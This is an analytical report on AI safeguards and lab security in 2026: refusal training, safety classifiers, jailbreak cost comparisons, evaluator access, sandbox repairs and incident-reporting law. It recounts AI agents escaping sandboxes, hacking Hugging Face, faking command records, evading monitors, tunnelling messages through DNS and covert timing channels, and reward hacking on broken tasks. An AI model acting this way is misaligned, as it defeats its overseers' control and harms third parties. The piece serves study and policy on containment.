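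The benefit lasted after all the models had gone through the same later safety training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a lab could try this on a model it has nearly finished.

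The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options. This suggests that it barely had a preference, and a frontier model may have less room to improve. Choosing well on a questionnaire is also easier than behaving well during a long task. Mythos 5, for example, recognised real systems far more often in Anthropic's later tests than during its attack. Tests of this kind of pretraining on agents with real tools would be more convincing.

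### How deep refusal training goes

After pretraining, labs teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it good refusals and rewarding it for producing its own. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly changed the first few words of an answer.

Researchers compared safety-trained versions of two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with versions that had only been pretrained. On harmful requests, the two versions of each model differed a lot at the start of an answer and much less further in. The researchers also started the pretrained-only Llama 2's answers with a stock refusal such as "I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Refusal training could apparently get most of its effect by teaching a model how to begin its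 answers.

Models learn to refuse from the first word because the people who write their example refusals do so, and hardly anyone writes an example that starts to help and then refuses. A model that has learned to refuse immediately also rarely begins a harmful answer, so the reward system has little chance to correct one. Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests even though its safety training is easy to remove. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a handful of retraining steps undid most of that training, whereas the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps.

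Those models are now old, and researchers have found ways to make refusals persist further into an answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages. Across three models, this suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method. The improvement was nearly as large well into an answer, where the effect of the older training had mostly faded.

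*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal activity distinguishes it more clearly from a harmless one, even if the model keeps writing. Developers can check that signal at certain points and use it to stop the answer. Shallow refusals may therefore be due less to a model's inability to detect harm than to training that didn't connect detection to what the model writes next.

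It is harder to say how deep refusals go in the leading commercial models, because outsiders would need those models' weights to repeat Qi and colleagues' comparison.

### Classifiers around the finished model

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. It uses AI models to generate many examples of each, then trains the classifiers to tell them apart. When a new danger appears, the company can revise the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents this flexibility as a strength of the method.

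The early version needed a lot of compute and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that evaluates each answer together with the question that led to it. A first check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate check. The first check reuses calculations the main model has already made, so it adds almost no compute. In a trial alongside live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used about a fortieth of the compute of the team's first version of the new design.

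Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single method that would get the final system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in detail. Nobody found one that worked on all eight.

The evidence for steady improvement is fairly good, although serious failures are so rare that chance can distort the comparison. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the first version of the new design. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the lower count could have been luck. But the next version had five failures in 569,000 attempts, compared with about 11 expected at the old rate, and two good results in a row are less likely to be luck.

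All the researchers worked at Anthropic. The classifiers in these experiments covered weapons, not hacking. Experts outside the paid testing programme defeated an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust.

### An outside comparison of four models

Labs usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which doesn't help anyone choose between companies. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, compared four commercial models under the same conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable method that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

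FAR.AI found no method of bypassing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that worked in every area tested, and it put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It found such methods for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Grok 4.5 was the weakest, at $58 for a method that worked in every area and $24 for one that worked for hacking alone.

The dollar amounts depend on FAR.AI's own tools and assume an attacker who makes little effort, so the $14,000 figure for Claude is not a general estimate of what it costs to break the model. A skilled attacker would do better, and for some of the models expertise increased the number of successful methods about tenfold. The ranking is more informative than the dollar amounts because all four models faced the same attacks.

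FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known type that other companies already defend against. If so, xAI and Google left their models exposed because they had not done the engineering work to apply known defences. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered protection.

Weak safeguards at one company also reduce how much strong ones elsewhere protect the public, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok next.

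### What blocking costs defenders

Strong safeguards can also block defensive work, as Hugging Face found during its investigation in July 2026. It wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work required sending a model large amounts of genuine attack code, which the commercial models it tried first refused to process.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's network. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. It also wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", meaning models that run on a lab's servers.

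Published refusal rates obscure this kind of problem. A rate of one in 2,000 is an average over all traffic, most of which is unrelated to the forbidden subjects, whereas almost everything incident responders send looks like an attack. There are so few responders that a lab could refuse all of them and still report a very low average.

A lab can make exceptions for trusted users more easily when the safeguard is a classifier than when it is filtered training data. OpenAI gave METR's reviewers access to a model without its classifiers, and a lab could do the same for an incident team whose identity it had checked, provided it could grant access within hours. A lab can't restore knowledge it left out of training in this way, but O'Brien and colleagues propose a partial equivalent, in which the lab keeps sensitive knowledge in a separate database and opens it only to trusted users.

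Restricting open models has a similar drawback. Z.ai later delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A longer delay would keep the model from criminals, but also from other companies that find themselves in Hugging Face's position.

### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. That spring Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after what it called an experimental release of the model. A company that publishes its report late may still have tested the model before release, but outsiders can't check this until the public is already using the model.

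Testers were still complaining in the summer of 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some had days for testing when they used to have weeks. Testers often have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they run out of requests as well as time.

Short tests are least reliable when safeguards are strong. In Anthropic's experiments, people who fully defeated the old classifiers needed 27 hours on average, and the one person who fully defeated the first version of the new design needed 100. An outside tester with three eight-hour days could easily have failed to defeat either system, and would then have reported them as equally strong. Automated testing like FAR.AI's partly makes up for the limited time, but only if the lab allows enough requests.

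Good tests of hacking skill are also getting expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier lab replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would save money but is alarming after the Hugging Face breach.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because labs let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. A tester who insists on three more weeks may not be invited back.

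The labs say the final weeks before release matter less than they seem to, because they test models throughout development. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all built in-house systems for this testing, which can catch a weakness while there is still time to train it away. Early testing is worthwhile for that reason, but most of it stays inside the companies. Anthropic argued that month that common safety tests can mislead, since a model may refuse a single question and then comply over a longer conversation.

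Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training too. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote. More time before release would help against misuse by customers, but would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

Developers sometimes delay a release to do more safety work. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, when Sam Altman said it needed more safety tests. FAR.AI mentions a lab that recently held back a launch until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready.

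With open models, the important deadline is the publication of the weights, because until then the developer can still respond to a bad test result by withholding them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, a short gap of 11 days. British and American government testers examined the model's hacking skills for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3.1 Pro had a gap of 12 days, from 23 October to 4 November.

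### Does late mean weak?

How much effort a lab makes and what it is trying to prevent seem to matter more than the stage at which it adds safeguards. The four models in FAR.AI's comparison all had safeguards when they were released to the public, yet the cost of defeating those safeguards varied more than 200-fold. Filtering worked well for biology and poorly for hacking. These results don't show the simple pattern that believers in secure by design would expect, in which the earliest protections are the strongest.

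The stage does affect what happens to a protection after release:

| Protection | If someone copies the weights | To change it, a lab has to |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays, and resists a good deal of retraining | Train the model again |
| Examples of good conduct | Stays, and survives ordinary later training | Repeat at least the end of base training |
| Refusal training | Stays, but in older models a little retraining removed it | Repeat the later training |
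| Classifiers | Gone | Retrain a much smaller program |

A lab that keeps its weights secret has good reason to rely on classifiers, since attackers keep inventing new methods and it needs to respond quickly. It also has good reason to filter the most dangerous biology out of its training data. Filtering takes under 1% of training compute, so skipping it saves very little money, and few customers would miss the material. Filtering would also still offer protection if the weights were stolen, while classifiers alone would leave the lab exposed. The two methods are also likely to fail for different reasons.

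Moonshot's cuts only modestly reduced the model's hacking ability, and deeper cuts might have damaged its ordinary coding. For now, a lab that sells a strong coding model has to control hacking mostly with classifiers, account checks and monitoring.

Those controls delay public access to dangerous skills. AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also warns that open models' growing hacking skill creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." If only classifiers keep the public from using a dangerous skill in a closed model, people may be able to download an open model with the same skill about half a year later. Software makers can use those months to fix flaws, perhaps with help from the closed model.

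Classifiers also provide no protection when a lab turns them off. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. In the same month, agents running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server during a test for which OpenAI had disabled its classifiers.

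## Security inside the lab before a model is released

Before 2026, the labs' written promises for the period before release dealt mainly with theft of model weights, and much less with models escaping from tests. After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and rebuilt their test environments. Many of the repairs were ordinary security measures. About a month after OpenAI announced its first repairs, another of its models reached the internet.

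### Five levels of protection for the weights

RAND's study of model weights sets out five security levels, one for each attacker on its scale:

| Level | Whom a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A lone professional making a moderate effort |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state service, in most of its standard operations |
| 5 | The best state services, in most of their top-priority operations |

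The levels measure how hard it is for someone to steal the weights, not for a model to escape. Some controls, such as limits on outgoing traffic, slow both theft and escape.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written before the July break-ins, puts the frontier labs at roughly level 3. This is one writer's overall judgement, without separate scores for each lab. According to the essay, Anthropic had already adopted one level 4 measure, which lets only approved programs run, and had capped how fast data can leave its network. At a hypothetical cap of one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. Anthropic's cap did not meet level 4, however, because it was in the network and level 4 requires it to be in hardware.

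A Level 3 rating now seems too high for the companies as a whole, since Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code on a tiny fraction of a criminal group's budget. This doesn't test the rating directly, because a lab may guard its weights much more closely than its code, and there is no sign that Hacktron got near the weights.

### When the promises take effect

All 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025 promise protections at deployment, and 11 promise to secure the weights. Eight set conditions for halting development. In the three policies below, the trigger is what a model is able to do:

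| Policy and trigger | Applies during development | Waits for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" ability | Security controls | Safeguards against severe harm |
| OpenAI, "Critical" ability | Security controls and safeguards | – |
| Google DeepMind, "critical capability levels" | Weight security, plus a safety review before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research skills | Safety review for other abilities |
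| Anthropic, capability thresholds (until February 2026) | Weight security | Protections against misuse |

Google DeepMind's policy cites RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends about level 2 for models that give serious help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. The revised standard no longer required protection against insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. One argument for the change is that it is very hard to stop people whose job is to work on those systems, and a promise that a lab can't keep is of little use. But RAND's level 3 covers insiders, and a standard does little to constrain a company that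 can relax it days before it applies.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause. It justified this in its revised policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), by describing what could happen if one developer paused while others carried on. Anthropic does publish a list of the models it uses internally, grouped by family, and a roadmap of its security goals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises both but notes that the roadmap shows how far the company's security is from where the company wants it to be in about a year.

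Tying safeguards to a model's capabilities is a reasonable way to protect against theft, because a more capable model is worth more to a thief. It works less well for break-ins, because a test environment with an accidental route to the internet is dangerous with any model that can use that route. These policies don't require added safeguards just because such a route exists.

### Why start with the internal models

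*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs should give their internal models the strongest protection first, because some of them are more dangerous than any model on sale. Labs keep versions without safety training for testing. They also train some models to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour, and fine-tune others to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone malicious obtained it. Some internal models can reach the systems that train and run other models. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that even an ordinary model in development may not have finished its safety training.

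The essay proposes that each lab list all its internal models and automatically identify which ones need full testing. Any model riskier than the lab's best public one would get protection that could withstand attacks by a leading state intelligence service. Starting with a few models costs less than securing the whole company at once, and it lets the lab try out the stricter rules before extending them.

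OpenAI's policy partly covers models before release, because its "Critical" rules apply whether or not the company plans to release the model. But according to the essay, an untested model can't trigger the rules, and a model can be riskier than every public one without reaching Critical.

In the Hugging Face breach, an internal research model led the attack several weeks before OpenAI first rated a model, Astra, as Critical. The research model may have fallen short of that threshold, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in *many* well-protected systems, or to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Whether or not it met the threshold, the rule for dangerous internal models provided no extra protection against it.

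The main objection is that strict controls slow down researchers, who constantly change internal models. In response, the essay recommends asking staff which controls they could accept, since they will resist rules that make their work miserable.

### OpenAI's repair plan

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes limiting outgoing connections from its research computers to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tests have no access to the live internet and may use only a service that supplies stored copies of online material. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a test from changing its own network boundary.

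OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by a model to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the program from the real one. Its plan puts one network barrier around the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster. The agents had used a shared package server to get around the old sandbox, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

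OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful AI investigators. The detectors are a more independent layer than a monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

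OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run if they can't establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, that rule would have stopped the ExploitGym tests about five hours sooner, before the agents got into OpenAI's store of secrets.

OpenAI also wants its models to attack the company's research systems continuously and report the weak points. A single protocol will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop or restart a run, and who coordinates warnings to victims. OpenAI is training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents.

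| Repair | Established practice or an answer to a new threat? |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic only to approved destinations | Established. Anthropic set its own clusters to block outgoing traffic by default in a security drive that began in April |
| Virtual machines and two network barriers | Established, though few companies have had to contain software that looks for unknown flaws |
| AI agents that attack the sandbox | New threat. Anthropic had used its models this way since developing Mythos Preview |
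| Monitoring during training and tests | Established at OpenAI for most coding use and many training runs, but not for these tests |
| Clear authority to stop a run | Established |
| Agents that distrust each other and give up on broken tasks | New threat |

The last repair addresses a pattern OpenAI found in its own records. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but agents that couldn't solve a task honestly were much more likely to look for another way.

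### Astra and the summer's pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the controls OpenAI imposed, including isolated test environments, encryption, protection for the weights, and limits on tools and network access. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer.

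In this case the written policy worked roughly as intended. A test result triggered safeguards during development, and OpenAI delayed a valuable product. But OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face breach, so it is impossible to tell how strictly it would have applied the policy otherwise.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.

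| Lab | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its practice tasks | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks from late July |
| Anthropic | Riskier practice tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | 6 to 11 days in late September |

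Anthropic was slow to disclose its summer training pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so the pause had probably begun when Anthropic took that position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

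Both companies stopped work while competing with rivals, which counts against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so it could choose what to stop and when to restart.

### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic began strengthening its security months before the July discoveries. It says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and paused most new features. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights or customer data. The work improved protection against theft and monitoring of the company's own coding agents. But Anthropic admits that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and the break-ins came through evaluations.

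The new measures start with a classifier that monitors cyber evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has moved its high-risk hacking tests into stronger sandboxes and is asking its unreleased models to try to break out of them. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

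Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules, which it also follows itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone confirms this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers check that each task has a solution.
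- The prompt sets out what the model may attack, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a description of the environment.
- A monitor watches throughout and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

Long before 2026, human penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, normally checked the connection and agreed the scope in writing. The escape rehearsal and the check for impossible tasks address the newer problem of a tester's tool that looks for its own way around an obstacle.

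For evaluations that still need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that leaves its permitted targets. The rules would have prevented the July incidents if everyone had followed them, but Anthropic doesn't explain who will check that they do. That matters because Anthropic and Irregular had both believed their sandbox was closed.

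Anthropic also tried to remove a cause of the behaviour. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of its practice environments, including broken tasks and ways to earn a reward by cheating. To test the effect of such flaws, researchers trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the version from before this training behaved much better. This is good evidence that fixing practice tasks addresses one cause of the behaviour. The fix is incomplete, though, because Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings and left bad tasks in use.

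### The escape of 20 September

An incident during training tested OpenAI's repairs 33 days after the company first announced them. An agent was supposed to find obscure information without using the live internet. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent got stuck, began probing its restrictions and tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the attempt.

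The agent could still reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and used it to send messages to the chatbot. It first asked a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

When a model found the internet during RL training at OpenAI, monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand, though OpenAI's rule gives them 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the run.

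The August repairs had mixed results. Detection was far better than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the network limits and the shutdown both failed. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe by assuming that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would notice if it did, but only the second assumption held.

Hackers have smuggled data through address look-ups for more than 20 years, and a standard network review should cover this technique. NDTV Profit lists two layers of network blocking among the fixes, but the August plan already included two layers for high-risk work. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't classed a search exercise as high-risk, or perhaps the second layer had the same gap as the first.

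*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. If Transluce is right, there was another failure that weekend besides the chatbot messages.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September to 1 October. The wider pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run, by 25 September at the latest.

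### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. It has built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages for them to practise on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify loosening it, but hasn't described those safeguards.

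This is close to what security professionals demanded in July, but it isn't a full air gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said physically disconnecting the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he doubted the extra security would justify doing so.

The rules for starting a training run may also get stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would fix much of the timing problem in the older policies, because the duty would begin with training rather than with a release or a dangerous test score. The proposal is so far a set of early guidelines, and OpenAI describes a full safety case, of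 the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

### Evidence that the repairs work

OpenAI's best figures concern the model's behaviour. OpenAI added tempting targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks honestly. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test around a known failure and had trained Astra with that failure in mind. An unfamiliar temptation would be a harder test. The agent that found the DNS resolver failed a test of that kind 19 days after OpenAI published these results, though it may not have been an Astra model.

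During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the rebuilt environment. The agents escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Some communicated by altering data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. They also found a way to exploit Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the fault in February without realising it was a security risk, and had not released a new version.

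OpenAI fixed what the agents found and concluded that there was no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That conclusion does not rule out routes that take some effort or escapes that the monitors would detect. In September the monitors did detect the escape, but the run continued for hours.

Outside ratings provide little information about a lab's security before a model is released. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades companies on safety as a whole. In earlier editions, a panel of experts assigned the grades using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. That method can credit a lab for a good plan but can't detect a flaw in its sandbox. FAR.AI's leaderboard is based on real attacks, but only on models the public can already use.

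METR and Redwood Research came closer to an inspection in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

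## What the law requires the labs to report

No law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. California's reporting law covers unreleased models but, with one narrow exception, applies only to incidents that injure people or do enormous damage. The European Union's law also covers less serious harm but may not apply to unreleased models. State attorneys general seeking information have had to rely on other powers, such as those under consumer-protection law.

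### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Two similar laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and they define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of these:

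1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

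A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

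The first category is narrow. If a thief copied all of a lab's weights, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft under this category unless somebody got hurt. The legislature had a broader definition available, since the one in SB 53's whistleblower section also counts damage to property.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours, on the same basis |
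| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary of reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

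If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The later laws, in New York and Illinois, better define when the reporting period begins. A lab in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation ends. In New York and Illinois, a lab has 72 hours to report from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 29 days after writing it up. That delay would be hard to defend under the New York and Illinois wording if those laws covered such break-ins.

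Even then, the report would have gone to a state office, and none of the three laws requires a lab to tell the victim. The reports are exempt from public-records requests and need to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

California's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine if they don't. A $1 million fine is hardly a deterrent for a large developer like OpenAI, which spends more than that every two days reviewing its old records.

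SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The duty to follow published policies may matter more than incident reporting, because a lab can violate it without hurting anyone. But each lab writes its own policy, so it can avoid violations by promising less.

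### Applying California's definition to the breach

The first three categories don't cover the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a few days after OpenAI's announcement, and found each of them uncertain.

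They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. But the agents might also just have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence for deception has since become stronger. METR found in August that agents had faked the records of some commands and, according to Constantin, that they had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI can reply that the tampering never affected the logs its monitors see. But the definition seems to require only the use of deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, so a court could decide that a failed attempt counts.

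The next element is whether the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this element is arguably met, and theirs is the better reading of the text. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

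Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. Arnold and Llerena argue that better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in AI do too. They also argue that a breach with limited costs and no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties. However, the statute refers to risk and doesn't require harm to have happened. The breach also involved two kinds of conduct included in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The agents had administrator-level access to several clusters and could have done much more damage.

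The wording still favours OpenAI, because the manner of the deception has to demonstrate the increased risk. The faked records METR found were small, obvious trials. An impressive break-in combined with clumsy deception may not meet that requirement.

A definition with several uncertain elements is harder to meet than any one element alone. Suppose a lawyer put the chance that the breach met the deception element at 70%, the evaluation element at 85% and the catastrophic risk element at 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that the breach was reportable is about 18% (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.30). The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on several contested conditions. A regulator often needs the report to find out whether the conditions hold.

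Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR published its evidence of faked records 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which doesn't suggest that the new evidence changed the office's position.

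State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would probably have been easier to apply, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of technical controls, without requiring proof of deception. But it also required the incident to increase the risk of catastrophic harm, which is the hardest element to meet, and OpenAI could have made much the same argument about it.

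### Applying the European duty

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the leading labs' models. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce it was due to begin in August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

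The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, covers anything that leads directly or indirectly to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than 50 casualties or $1 billion. It is also vague, and the draft guidance doesn't help the labs much. As the law firm Freshfields points out, the guidance covers high-risk AI systems under a different article and leaves out Article 55.

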